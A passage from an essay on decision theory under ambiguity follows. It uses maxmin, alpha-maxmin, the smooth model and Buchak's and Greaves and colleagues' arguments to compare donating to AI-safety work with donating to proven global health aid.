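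The set also doesn't have to contain every logically possible probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set from a person's choices. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount, and would pay at most $40 for either bet on the unknown urn, chooses as if the urn held between 40 and 60 red balls, even if they know it could hold any number from 0 to 100.

The set of priors in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is hard to interpret because it mixes beliefs with attitudes toward ambiguity. A person with a wider set may have less information or may be more cautious, and their choices do not show which. If the set represents only information, then everyone who follows the rule has the same extreme attitude, since they all consider only the worst case. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) offer an alternative to maxmin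 that separates beliefs from attitudes.

The donor therefore has to decide which priors to admit, and a single low estimate can determine the choice. Some superforecasters put the probability of extinction by AI close to zero. A donor who admits their estimates rates the AI grant near zero, whatever the other forecasters think. To rate it above 200, the donor would have to exclude every prior below the break-even point. With r fixed at 1 in 100,000, the break-even baseline is 0.25%, the AI experts' 25th percentile.

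High estimates don't affect the maxmin donor's choice. If the estimate for the AI grant under the most optimistic prior were 8 million lives instead of 8,000, the donor would still choose aid, even if aid saved only 9 people. It is hard to believe that a donor who wants to do as much good as possible should ignore every estimate but the lowest. The obvious remedy is to give the other estimates some weight.

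### Giving the best case some weight

Alpha-maxmin is a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities:

V(f) = α × lowest + (1 − α) × highest.

When α is 1, this rule is maxmin, and when α is 0, the person considers only the best case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had suggested a similar rule for choices without probabilities.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, reached a similar formula by keeping Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions except the preference for hedging. They call one option "unambiguously" better than another if the person still prefers it after both are mixed in the same proportion with any third option. They prove that this happens exactly when the option does at least as well under every prior in a certain set, which they interpret as the ambiguity the person perceives. The person's rating of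 any option then lies between its lowest and highest expected utility over the set, and its position in that range shows the person's attitude to ambiguity.

The set of priors is subjective in this theory, so two people with the same evidence may perceive different amounts of ambiguity. The weight α can also vary between options, but it must be the same for options whose values rise and fall together across the priors. For a given set, maxmin is the most ambiguity-averse attitude.

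In the running example, the AI grant is worth 8α + 8,000(1 − α) lives. This is less than the 200 lives from aid only if α is above about 97.6%. A donor who gives 90% of the weight to the worst case values the AI grant at about 807 lives, four times as much as aid.

The threshold is so high because the range covers three orders of magnitude. A 10% weight on 8,000 adds 800 lives to the average, while the bottom of the range can never add more than 8. Lowering the bottom from 8 to 0 moves the threshold only from 97.6% to 97.5%, but capping the baseline probability at 1% lowers the top from 8,000 to 800 and the threshold to about 76%. If the AI grant's range were 80 to 320 lives, like the range for GiveWell's grant in the DRC, any weight above 50% on the worst case would favour aid. Uncertainty that raises the top of the range therefore makes the AI grant look better to anyone who gives the best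 case any weight.

Ellsberg's urn gives a rough idea of how extreme a weight of 97.6% is. If someone treats all 101 compositions as possible, a bet on red is worth α × $0 + (1 − α) × $100 to them. Someone who would pay $40 for the bet has an α of 0.6, which makes the AI grant worth about 3,205 lives. A donor whose α is high enough to choose aid would pay no more than $2.40 for the bet. This comparison assumes that α is the same for urns and charities, which Ghirardato and colleagues do not require.

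Alpha-maxmin also depends only on the worst and best expected values. Suppose most of the evidence pointed to about 20 lives for the AI grant, and only one optimistic study allowed 8,000. The grant's rating would be the same as if most of the evidence pointed to 7,000. A donor who thinks some priors are more credible than others needs a different rule.

### The smooth model

The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff and colleagues puts probabilities on the priors themselves:

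V(f) = the sum over all P of μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)]).

The donor works out the option's expected utility under each prior P, applies φ to each result, and averages these values, weighting each by μ(P), the probability that P is the right prior. The utility function u describes the donor's attitude to risk, μ describes beliefs, and φ describes the attitude to ambiguity. If φ is concave, gains under favourable priors count for less than equal gains under unfavourable ones, and the donor is ambiguity-averse. If φ is linear, the donor is ambiguity-neutral, and the rule is the same as expected utility with the μ-weighted average of the priors.

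Klibanoff and colleagues' motivating example is a manager who consults several experts, gets a different probability from each, and has some idea of how credible each one is. The manager might think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but regard that 20% as softer information than a 20% chance in a lottery. In their account, an ambiguity-averse person acts more cautiously on the softer 20%.

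Suppose the donor gives even odds to the two extreme priors, 8 lives and 8,000, and counts each life as one unit of utility. Applying φ, averaging, and converting back into lives gives three very different answers:

- A neutral donor takes the ordinary average, which is 4,004 lives.
- If φ is the logarithm, the result is the geometric mean, the square root of 8 × 8,000, or about 253 lives.
- If φ(x) = −1/x, the result is the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/8 + 1/8,000), or about 16 lives.

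The last two functions have constant relative aversion of 1 and 2. The neutral and logarithmic donors choose the AI grant, while the donor with an aversion of 2 chooses aid. The choice switches at an aversion of about 1.04, so a donor only slightly more averse than the logarithmic donor should choose aid.

Greater ambiguity aversion gives more weight to the lower end of the range. The ordinary average depends mostly on the upper figure, the geometric mean responds equally to proportional changes in either figure, and the harmonic mean depends mostly on the lower one. With an aversion of 2 and even odds, the rating is at most twice the lower figure, however large the upper one is. As aversion grows without limit, the smooth model approaches maxmin, and the AI grant's rating approaches 8.

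The donor could instead follow the manager in the example and treat the forecasting groups as the experts. With r at 1 in 300,000, the AI grant is worth 101 lives using the superforecasters' median and 800 using the AI experts' median. The table compares the rules on both ranges, with the aid grant worth 200 lives throughout.

| Rule | AI grant, priors of 8 and 8,000 | AI grant, priors of 101 and 800 |
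|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 8 | 101 |
| Alpha-maxmin, 90% on the lowest | 807 | 171 |
| Alpha-maxmin, 75% on the lowest | 2,006 | 276 |
| Smooth model, neutral | 4,004 | 451 |
| Smooth model, logarithmic | 253 | 285 |
| Smooth model, aversion of 2 | 16 | 180 |

The narrower range changes the choice only for the donor who puts 90% of the weight on the lowest value. This donor chooses the AI grant when its value could be anything from 8 to 8,000, but chooses aid when the range is 101 to 800, even though the grant's worst case is then much better.

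A more ambiguity-averse donor also has to be more confident in the optimistic prior to choose the AI grant. If the only two priors are 8 and 8,000, a neutral donor chooses the grant when the chance that 8,000 is right is above 2.4%. The threshold is 47% for the logarithmic donor and 96% for the donor with an aversion of 2.

These figures have two difficulties. The first is that the donor turned to a set of priors because the evidence did not support a single probability, yet the smooth model requires a single probability for each prior. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that these probabilities express beliefs about something definite, such as which expert is best informed, and that a cautious φ makes up for how soft they are. They derive φ partly from how a person would bet on which prior is right. One could settle a bet on an urn's contents by emptying the urn, but nobody knows how to settle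 a bet on whether the baseline probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.4% or 3%.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, have since derived the smooth model from preferences over ordinary options alone, so such bets are no longer needed. They study a special case in which the person believes that the true probabilities can be recovered from data. This assumption fits repeated draws from an urn but not a catastrophe that can happen only once.

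The other difficulty is that results with the logarithm and −1/x depend on where the donor starts counting. The calculations above count only the lives gained by this grant. Suppose instead that the donor has already saved 1,000 people with earlier gifts and applies φ to the running total. With an aversion of 2, the AI grant then gives a total equivalent to about 1,813 lives, or 813 from the grant itself, and the donor chooses it over aid. The same donor, with the same beliefs and φ, therefore makes opposite decisions depending on whether past donations count. An exponential φ, which Klibanoff and colleagues derive as the case of constant ambiguity aversion, avoids this problem because adding a fixed number of lives under every prior doesn't change how the options rank. But the donor must still decide what to count, and the choice can change again if the donor evaluates the state of the whole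 world.

### Risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion pull apart

So far the donor has been averse to ambiguity but neutral about risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out how charitable choices change when a donor is averse to risk, ambiguity, or both. In a 2019 lecture for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, she described a person's attitude to risk as a balance between prudence, which means making sure that things don't go too badly, and venturesomeness, which means keeping a chance that they go very well.

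Buchak compares three kinds of programme:

- A steady increase programme does a small, reliable amount of good, as bednets or cash transfers do.
- Existential insurance lowers the probability of something terrible. Her examples include campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons.
- An existential lottery raises the probability of something wonderful, such as the colonization of Mars.

In her example, the terrible event has a utility of −100, the neutral state 0, and the wonderful event 100. The steady programme adds slightly more than 1 in the neutral state. Insurance moves 0.01 of probability from the terrible event to the neutral state, and the lottery moves 0.01 from the neutral state to the wonderful event. All three add 1 to expected utility, so a donor who cares only about expected utility is indifferent between them.

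Buchak models risk avoidance by giving less weight to good outcomes that happen only in a small share of cases. Suppose the terrible and wonderful events each have a 5% chance, and the donor squares the probability of doing at least as well as each level, as the cautious donor did with the clinic. Before any grant, the world has a 95% chance of avoiding the terrible event, which gets a weight of 0.9025. Insurance raises the chance to 96% and the weight to 0.9216, an increase worth 1.91 when multiplied by 100. The lottery raises the chance of the wonderful event from 5% to 6% and its weight from 0.0025 to 0.0036, which is worth only 0.11. The steady programme is still worth 1, so a risk-avoidant donor prefers insurance to the steady programme, and the steady programme to the lottery.

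Buchak introduces ambiguity by letting the change in probability range from 0.01 − s to 0.01 + s, and rates programmes by alpha-maxmin. (She puts α on the highest value, so her α is the 1 − α used here.) With weight α on the lowest value, insurance and the lottery are each worth 1 + 100s × (1 − 2α), which is less than 1 when α is more than one half. An ambiguity-averse donor therefore prefers the steady programme to insurance and the lottery, and is indifferent between those two.

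A donor with both attitudes prefers the steady programme to the lottery, but could rank insurance above or below the steady programme. The table continues the example with s at its maximum of 0.01, so the programmes might achieve nothing or twice what the donor expects.

| Attitude | Steady programme | Insurance | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Risk-avoidant | 1.00 | 1.91 | 0.11 |
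| Ambiguity-averse (60% on the lowest) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ambiguity-averse (90% on the lowest) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Risk-avoidant and ambiguity-averse (60%) | 1.00 | 1.54 | 0.10 |
| Risk-avoidant and ambiguity-averse (90%) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

With these numbers, the donor who has both attitudes stops preferring insurance when the weight on the worst case reaches about 74%.

Buchak argues that risk avoidance alone cannot justify a preference for proven aid, although people often explain the preference that way. A risk-avoidant donor would prefer a programme that works like insurance, while a risk-seeking donor would prefer one that works like a lottery. If the programmes are equally good on average, only an ambiguity-averse donor can prefer the steady programme to both, and even that donor may not if they feel strongly about risk.

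Buchak stresses that she assumes the programmes are equally good on average to isolate the effect of the attitudes, and that it would be unrealistic to expect this of real programmes. When the averages differ, her results show only which way each attitude pushes the choice. In the running example, even odds on 8 and 8,000 make the AI grant about twenty times as good as aid on average, so the donor chooses aid only if ambiguity aversion is strong enough to outweigh that difference. If the grant's average were below 200, aid would be ahead even without ambiguity aversion. Her results also assume that the terrible event is far worse than the present world, with its poverty and disease, and whether it is depends on how one adds up people's welfare.

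Her example also makes only the programme's effect ambiguous. The donor knows exactly how likely the terrible event is without the grant, whereas in the running example that probability is ambiguous too. The preference for insurance comes from caring about how the whole world turns out, so it does not carry over to a donor who cares only about the lives gained by the grant. In her written analysis, Buchak leaves open the separate question of whose attitudes a donor should adopt when the money is for other people.

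### What donors do

Most of the evidence on ambiguity aversion comes from bets for money, and people are not averse to all ambiguity. Ghirardato and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Tversky in which pedestrians in Berkeley would pay an average of about $41 for bets on the temperature in San Francisco and about $25 for similar bets on Istanbul, each with a $100 prize. They also cite experiments by Heath and Tversky suggesting that people may seek out ambiguity on subjects where they feel competent. If that holds for charity, people who work on AI may mind the ambiguity of the AI grant less than other donors do.

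Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, tested the connection with real charities. They recruited 1,506 people, representative of the British population, and kept 1,245 after excluding those who failed more than one comprehension or attention check. Each participant earned 75p by filling in questionnaires and could then give some or all of it to either a "sure-thing" charity, which provided bednets, cash transfers or deworming, or a "probabilistic" charity, which worked on the risk of pandemics, nuclear war or AI. The AI charity was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

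About 36% of participants gave something, and 84.7% of those chose the sure-thing charity. Ambiguity aversion would lead donors to choose this way, but a direct measure of each person's aversion did not predict which charity they chose. The researchers asked participants how much they would accept for a bet on an urn with known contents and for one on an urn with unknown contents. By this measure, 34% were ambiguity-averse, 47% were neutral and 19% preferred ambiguity. A separate measure of risk aversion did not predict the choice either. Follow-up tests indicated that any effect was probably very small.

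Donors' beliefs about the charities seem to matter more. People who gave to a probabilistic charity tended to rate its impact higher and that of the sure-thing charity lower. Someone who thinks nets do more good than AI research could choose nets without being averse to ambiguity. But people's dislike of the uncertainty may have partly shaped their views of impact, or, because they rated the charities after choosing, they may have adjusted their ratings to match their choice.

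Near the end of the experiment, each participant could give from a second sum to one randomly chosen charity. Of those who saw a sure-thing charity, 36% gave, compared with 23% of those who saw a probabilistic one, and gifts averaged 27p, compared with 21p. Measured ambiguity aversion again did not predict giving. People whose account of their past giving suggested that they cared about results, rather than the pleasure of giving, were relatively more willing to support the probabilistic charities. This is weak evidence because it was one significant result among many comparisons.

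Earlier experiments used simpler laboratory games, and their results were mixed. According to Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes, Exley found that people gave less when a donation was risky and they had to weigh it against money for themselves. Engel and Goerg found that uncertainty about whether a recipient needed help did not reduce generosity. Vives and FeldmanHall found that attitudes to ambiguity predicted how people treated others, while attitudes to risk did not. None of these experiments involved a choice between charities backed by different kinds of evidence.

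The stakes in the British experiment were under a pound, and attitudes to ambiguity measured with an urn may not carry over to giving. The two groups of charities also differ in more than ambiguity. In a follow-up survey, 101 people rated from 0 to 10 how well each charity's work could be quantified. Bednets scored 7.2 and the AI charity 3.6, but cash transfers, at 5.4, were not far above pandemic prevention, at 4.7. To isolate ambiguity, the researchers also ran a version of the choice that removed the charities' names and causes and kept little more than the difference in probabilities. Too few participants in that version gave money for it to show whether ambiguity alone puts donors off.

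## Ambiguity about the world and ambiguity about one's own effect

The calculations so far have rated each grant by the lives it saves. A donor could instead rate each grant by how well the whole world would go after it, including everything that would have happened anyway. Someone who maximizes expected utility makes the same choice either way, because the two scores differ only by the expected value of the world without the grant, which is the same for every grant. An ambiguity-averse donor can make opposite choices under the two scores, because that expected value varies between priors.

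World-level ambiguity aversion is a dislike of ambiguity about how good the world will be overall, while difference-making ambiguity aversion is a dislike of ambiguity about how much good one's own action does. The maxmin donor who chose aid had difference-making ambiguity aversion.

### Maxmin applied to the whole world

Without any grant, the expected number of deaths from an AI catastrophe is 8 billion × p, which is 8 million if the baseline p is 0.1% and 800 million if it is 10%. The table gives the expected deaths after each grant under the best and worst priors in the donor's set, minus the 200 lives that the aid grant saves.

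| Prior | No grant | Aid grant | AI grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best: p = 0.1%, r = 1 in 100,000 | 8,000,000 | 7,999,800 | 7,999,920 |
| Worst: p = 10%, r = 1 in 1,000,000 | 800,000,000 | 799,999,800 | 799,999,200 |

A maxmin donor who rates the whole world looks only at the bottom row. Expected deaths are about 800 million whatever the donor does, but the AI grant prevents 800 of them and the aid grant 200, so the donor chooses the AI grant. The beliefs and the rule are the same as before, and the choice is the opposite. (A catastrophe might also kill the people saved by the aid grant, which could lower its value under this prior to about 180 lives and would make the AI grant look slightly better still.)

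The AI grant wins whenever

L × (highest p) × (lowest r) > 200.

With L at 8 billion and the highest p at 10%, r must be at least 1 in 4 million under every prior. If the donor thinks r could be as low as 1 in 10 million, the AI grant prevents only 80 deaths in the worst case and the donor returns to aid. An r of 1 in 10 million would mean a billion dollars prevents about 0.01% of catastrophes, if each million does equal good. Such a low figure is hard to rule out.

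For a donor who counts only the grant's own effect, the condition uses the lowest p instead of the highest, so r must be at least 1 in 40,000. This minimum is a hundred times higher because the highest p is a hundred times the lowest.

The choice now depends on the highest p the donor admits. With the lowest r at 1 in a million, the AI grant wins only if that p is above 2.5%. The AI experts' median of 3% is just enough. A donor who admits nothing above 1%, the superforecasters' 75th percentile, expects 80 lives from the AI grant in the worst case and chooses aid. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of humanity's near-term extinction risk, from all causes, that run from around 1% to 50%. If the donor admitted a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe, the AI grant would be worth at least 4,000 lives. Difference-making maxmin uses only the lowest forecast in the set, and world-level maxmin uses only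 the highest. Both ignore the forecasts in between, which is an unattractive way to treat them.

The less extreme rules also give different results when donors rate the whole world instead of only their own effect. The table shows how many lives saved for certain would be as good as the AI grant, compared with 200 for aid. The smooth model again gives even odds to the priors under which the AI grant saves 8 and 8,000 lives, but now applies φ to the expected number of survivors.

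| Rule | Counting only the grant's effect | Rating the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 8 | 800 |
| Alpha-maxmin, 90% on the lowest | 807 | 728 |
| Alpha-maxmin, 75% on the lowest | 2,006 | 620 |
| Smooth model, neutral | 4,004 | 4,004 |
| Smooth model, logarithmic | 253 | about 4,210 |
| Smooth model, aversion of 2 | 16 | about 4,420 |

Under alpha-maxmin, the AI grant is now worth 800α + 80(1 − α) lives, so it becomes more attractive as ambiguity aversion, α, increases. It beats aid when α is above about 17%. For a donor who counts only the grant's effect, it beats aid when α is below about 97.6%. Donors between those figures choose the AI grant either way, so the distinction changes the choice only for donors who are extremely averse to ambiguity or who strongly seek it.

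In the smooth model, ambiguity aversion of the strengths tried here hardly matters when φ is applied to the total number of survivors in the world. That total is about 7.2 billion under one prior and 8 billion under the other, and even φ(x) = −1/x is nearly straight over that range. A donor with this φ behaves almost like a neutral one, and slightly favours whatever helps when p is high. Applying φ to the total also settles whether to count the donor's past gifts, since the total already includes them. But it leaves a moderately ambiguity-averse donor with hardly any reason to depart from the average of the priors.

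### Insurance, and work that may not succeed

The reversal happens because the AI grant does the most good under the priors where the world is in the most danger. If r is known to be 1 in a million, for instance, the AI grant prevents 8 deaths when p is 0.1% and 800 when p is 10%. It therefore slightly narrows the range of possible outcomes for the world, as insurance does. Aid prevents 200 deaths at either value of p, so it leaves the range unchanged. An ambiguity-averse donor who cares about how the world turns out therefore has a reason to prefer the AI grant.

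Now suppose p is known to be 1% and only r is ambiguous, between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Without a grant, expected deaths are 80 million under every prior. The AI grant would prevent between 80 and 800 of them, so it adds ambiguity, and a maxmin donor chooses aid. Rating the whole world instead of only the grant's effect makes no difference here, because the world without the grant has the same expected value under every prior. This is the situation in Buchak's example of existential insurance.

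When p and r are both ambiguous, the AI grant narrows the range for the world if p varies by a larger factor than r. In the running example, p varies by a factor of 100 and r by a factor of 10, so the grant narrows the range. If r varied by more than a factor of 100, the grant would widen it.

A simpler model gives the same result without using baselines. Suppose that a good future is worth 100, that aid adds 1 in any future, and that the donor's work on AI either prevents a catastrophe or has no effect. There are then three kinds of world.

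| Choice | Catastrophe whatever the donor does | Catastrophe unless the donor funds AI work | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| AI work | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the donor is sure that the work would be enough to prevent a catastrophe but doubts that it is needed. The first kind of world is then impossible. If the chance that the work is needed lies between 0.5% and 5%, AI work is worth 100 under every prior. Aid is worth between 96 and 100.5, because it would not prevent a catastrophe if one were coming. Maxmin selects AI work because its lowest value, 100, is higher than aid's, 96.

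Suppose instead that the AI work is certainly necessary but perhaps insufficient, so the third kind of world is impossible. Aid is worth 1 under every prior. If the AI work's chance of success lies between 0.5% and 5%, it is worth between 0.5 and 5, so maxmin selects aid.

A difference-making donor chooses aid in both cases, because in each one aid adds 1 and AI work adds between 0.5 and 5 in expectation.

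The AI grant in the running example combines the two cases. Ambiguity about p is doubt about whether the work is necessary, while ambiguity about r is doubt about whether it is sufficient. Forecasters disagree about whether a catastrophe would happen without work on controlling advanced AI. If they agreed that some such work was necessary and doubted only that it would be enough, the donor would be in the second case, which favours aid. A million dollars is also a small part of what the world spends on the problem, so the donor can't be confident that this particular grant is either necessary or sufficient.

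The two doubts may also be connected, because if AI is very hard to control, p is high and a million dollars of research may achieve almost nothing. A donor who believes this would pair the highest p with an r much lower than 1 in a million. Once that r falls below 1 in 4 million, the AI grant does less good than aid under the worst prior for the world, so there is no longer a case for treating it as insurance. Someone who is very worried about AI and very pessimistic about AI safety research should therefore give to aid, even if they judge the whole world by its worst prior.

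### Greaves and MacAskill's reply to the ambiguity objection

Greaves and MacAskill consider the objection that an ambiguity-averse altruist should prefer bednets to reducing extinction risk. They reply that this assumes the altruist dislikes ambiguity about their own effect. They think an altruist who is ambiguity-averse at all should care about ambiguity in the state of the world. (They also hold that ambiguity aversion is irrational in any case.)

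They illustrate the distinction with Ellsberg's urns. Suppose you already hold a ticket that pays $100 if someone draws a red ball from the unknown urn. You can now add a bet on black from either the known urn or the unknown one. If you look only at what the new bet adds, this is Ellsberg's original choice, and ambiguity aversion favours the known urn.

If you add a bet on black from the known urn, your expected total is between $50 and $150, depending on how many red balls the unknown urn contains. If you add a bet on black from the unknown urn instead, you have bet on both colours and are sure of $100. A maxmin bettor who considers the total therefore takes the second ambiguous bet, which cancels the ambiguity of the first.

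According to Greaves and MacAskill, the amount of near-term extinction risk is already extremely ambiguous, and they see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness, for example, would add to this ambiguity.

Their claim is modest, since a grant that leaves the ambiguity unchanged gives an ambiguity-averse donor no special reason to choose it. In the running example, the AI grant reduces the ambiguity only slightly. The second bet on the unknown urn completely offsets the first ticket, whereas the AI grant removes 800 expected deaths from a worst case of 800 million. A donor can't expect a million-dollar grant to eliminate ambiguity about the world. Aversion to that ambiguity only determines which prior the donor weights most when comparing 800 lives with 200.

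### Whether a benevolent donor should care about their own difference

If the two kinds of ambiguity aversion lead to different choices, the donor needs a reason to adopt one or the other. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022; peer-reviewed version in *Philosophical Studies*, Greaves et al. 2024) argue that a purely benevolent person would not be averse to risk or ambiguity in the difference they make. They say that many people prefer global health to reducing extinction risk even when they accept that the latter does more good in expectation, and attribute this to the riskiness of existential risk work. They have only anecdotal evidence of how common this preference is, and the British experiment with real charities does not support their explanation.

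Greaves and colleagues define pure benevolence as preferring one option to another if and only if it is better. A person with difference-making preferences prefers whichever option lets them make a bigger difference to how good things are. Greaves and colleagues set aside the sense of "making a difference" that means having a larger direct causal role. In their example, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who helps. This gives her a larger direct causal role but leaves the child worse off.

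On the more promising definition, the difference you make is how much better the outcome is if you act than if you do nothing. Jacinta makes a bigger difference, on this definition, by letting Abdullah jump.

This definition needs a clear idea of "doing nothing", which Greaves and colleagues grant only for the sake of argument. For a donor, doing nothing could mean leaving the money in the bank or spending it on something else, and it is not obvious why either should have special moral importance. If the idea is incoherent or has no moral importance, that is already an objection to preferences that depend on it.

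Wanting to make a large difference can seem odd even when the baseline is clear. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who plans to help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Someone who always wants to make a bigger difference should hope for the severe landslide. Because Jon cannot choose how bad the landslide is and will help either way, Greaves and colleagues don't rest their case on this example. Their main objections concern choices under uncertainty, where difference-making preferences can lead people to act against the good they are trying to promote.

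### A case against risk aversion about one's difference

In their first such case, Swap and sweeten, someone flips a fair coin, and the agent can do nothing or choose A, B or C. The table shows how good the world will be.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 |

Here x is a small positive amount. Greaves and colleagues argue in two steps that a benevolent person must prefer B to A:

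- B is at least as good as C on heads and better on tails, so B is better than C.
- A and C each give an even chance of a world worth 10 and a world worth 20. They differ only in which side of the coin goes with which world, so they are equally good.

It follows that B is better than A. B stochastically dominates A, meaning that B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach at least one level.

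Measured against doing nothing, however, A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, and B adds either 0 or 20 + x. Someone averse to risk in the difference they make will prefer A if x is small enough. Suppose their utility is the square root of the difference. A then scores √10, about 3.16, and B scores half of √(20 + x), so they prefer A for any x below 20. (The working paper puts the threshold for this utility function at 2.5, but the arithmetic gives 20.)

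A defender of difference-making would reject the second step. They would deny that A and C are equally good, because A is certain to improve the world and C has an even chance of changing nothing. This position is consistent, but it is hard to describe as concern for the world, because each level of goodness is as likely after A as after C.

### Two donors who defeat each other

The other argument considers several people acting at once. Rio and Renzo each choose between two interventions. Safe saves two lives for certain, but does a small harm equivalent to losing x lives. Risky has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. The two Risky interventions are linked, so if both choose Risky, one saves four lives and the other saves none.

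Suppose x is 0.5 and both again take the square root of the difference they make. Safe scores √1.5, about 1.22, and Risky scores 1. Each chooses Safe regardless of what the other does, and together they do as much good as saving three lives. Yet both know in advance that they would certainly save four if they both chose Risky, and they agree that this would be better.

Benevolent people can also end up with a worse result than they could have had, so Greaves and colleagues have to explain why this example is different. Two friends who want to have lunch together may go to different restaurants because each misjudges where the other is going, or both go to the worse restaurant because each expects the other to be there. In both cases the problem comes from their beliefs about each other, and a phone call would fix it.

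To exclude such cases, Greaves and colleagues define "strong collective defeat of goodness". A group's preferences are open to it if there is some situation in which the members agree on all the probabilities, but every stable combination of choices is worse in every state of the world than some other combination they could have chosen. A combination is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if nobody would want to change their own choice, given what the others are doing. People who share the same beliefs and maximize the expected value of the same utility function are never open to this kind of defeat, because the combination with the highest expected utility is always stable and no other combination is better in every state of the world.

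The argument then concludes that preferences averse to risk in the difference one makes are not truly benevolent, because they can lead to strong collective defeat and truly benevolent preferences cannot.

The first premise is the weaker of the two. Greaves and colleagues show that two people who care only about total lives saved can suffer strong collective defeat if one is more averse to risk than the other. The example works equally well if they differ in ambiguity aversion. Greaves and colleagues offer two replies. Perhaps benevolence requires one particular degree of risk aversion, so at least one of the pair falls short, or perhaps the definition of defeat should exclude such cases, since the pair could avoid the problem by agreeing on a common attitude. Rio and Renzo already have identical attitudes, yet the problem remains. Greaves and colleagues do not call their argument conclusive,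 but they find it unattractive to say that benevolence has nothing to do with what happens when many people have it.

### What carries over to ambiguity

Only the collective argument applies to ambiguity aversion. Greaves and colleagues point out that a difference-making doner who uses alpha-maxmin and is otherwise risk-neutral will never choose an option that is stochastically dominated under every prior. If one option has a higher expected value than another under every prior, it also makes a bigger expected difference under every prior, so its lowest and highest expected differences are both higher.

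In swap and sweeten with a fair coin, an ambiguity-averse donor rates B at 10 + x/2 and A at 10, and correctly chooses B. If the chance of tails could be anywhere between 40% and 60%, B's lowest rating is 8 + 0.4x, so the donor chooses A when x is small. But B no longer dominates A under every prior, because at a 40% chance of tails A is more likely to produce a world worth 20. The donor's choice is therefore not clearly worse for the world.

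For the collective argument, Greaves and colleagues return to the urns. Someone draws one ball from each. Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10 + x lives.

Let x be 0.5, and let the chance of black in the unknown urn lie between 40% and 60%. A bet on the known urn saves 5 lives in expectation, and a bet on the unknown urn saves between 4.2 and 6.3. If both women apply alpha-maxmin to the number of lives each expects to save herself, and put more than about 62% of the weight on the lowest value, they both choose the known urn. Exactly one of them wins when they choose the same urn, so they save 10 lives for certain, but would have saved 10.5 for certain if both had chosen the unknown urn.

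Things are better if both women are averse to ambiguity about the total. Suppose they use maxmin. If Rochana chooses the unknown urn, Bussaba should too, because together they would save 10.5 lives for certain, while choosing the known urn would save only 9.2 in the worst case. Both choosing the known urn is also stable, since if either switched alone, the worst case would fall from 10 to 9.2. World-level donors can therefore end up with the worse result, but they could avoid it by agreeing over the phone, as the friends at lunch could. Difference-making donors would still choose the known urn after talking.

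Donors to AI safety could face a similar situation. The donor in the earlier example did not know whether technical research or regulation would save 600 lives rather than 8, and did best by splitting the million. If two such donors can each fund only one project and both use difference-making maxmin, each compares a worst case of 8 lives with the 200 from aid and gives to aid. Together they save 400 lives, whereas one research grant and one regulation grant would have saved 608 in expectation under either prior.

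The original choice between the two grants is different, because all AI grants of the same kind do well or badly together. If a thousand donors each make the AI grant, they save between 8,000 and 8 million lives in expectation, depending on the prior, compared with 200,000 if they all choose aid (assuming that each grant does as much good as the last). Neither plan is better under every prior, so the donors who choose aid have not collectively defeated themselves. The argument from collective defeat shows that difference-making ambiguity aversion can lead groups astray, which is a reason to distrust it as an expression of benevolence, but not that giving to aid in the running example is a mistake.

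### Defences of difference-making

Greaves and colleagues do not claim that caring about one's own difference is always immoral. In a talk with the same title, Greaves says she is urging people to be careful with the idea, not to give it up. Someone who makes a bigger difference in the outcome-comparison sense, and is averse to risk or ambiguity only in the total, avoids all of these problems. But several replies try to preserve something closer to the original attitude.

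One response is to change how difference is measured. In Swap and sweeten, the donor could list each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare them position by position, ignoring which side of the coin produces each outcome. Doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. A now adds 10 in both positions, while B adds 10 and 10 + x, so the donor prefers B and no longer violates stochastic dominance. However, Rio and Renzo would still both choose Safe. The donor also gives up what made difference-making attractive, because the "difference" is no longer what the action changes in any actual state of the world.

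This revision would not help the case for the AI grant much either. If we rank outcomes from worst to best, the grant still turns catastrophe into survival in only a small fraction of cases, p × r, and changes nothing in the rest. A donor who is strongly averse to making no difference would still choose aid.

Another revision gives doing nothing no special role. The donor instead compares each option with each of the others, the kind of comparison that minimax regret also relies on. The usual drawback is that the ranking of two grants may depend on whether a third is available. Greaves and colleagues accept that measuring difference this way would avoid the problems they describe, but they doubt that people mean this when they talk about making a difference. They also say that combining it with risk aversion would lead to circular preferences.

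The special role of doing nothing also has strange effects when a donor advises others. Suppose a difference-making maxmin donor gives their own million to aid, and could persuade a foundation that is about to spend a million on the AI grant to switch to aid. Switching would have an effect ranging from a gain of 192 lives to a loss of 7,800, so the donor says nothing. If the foundation were planning to fund aid, persuading it to switch to the AI grant could lose 192 lives, so the donor would again say nothing. The advice depends on what the foundation already intends to do, although the facts about AI and malaria are the same in all these cases. A world-level maxmin donor would recommend the AI grant to everyone. Grants that may do harm make the problem worse, since doing nothing is then the only option that carries no risk of a loss.

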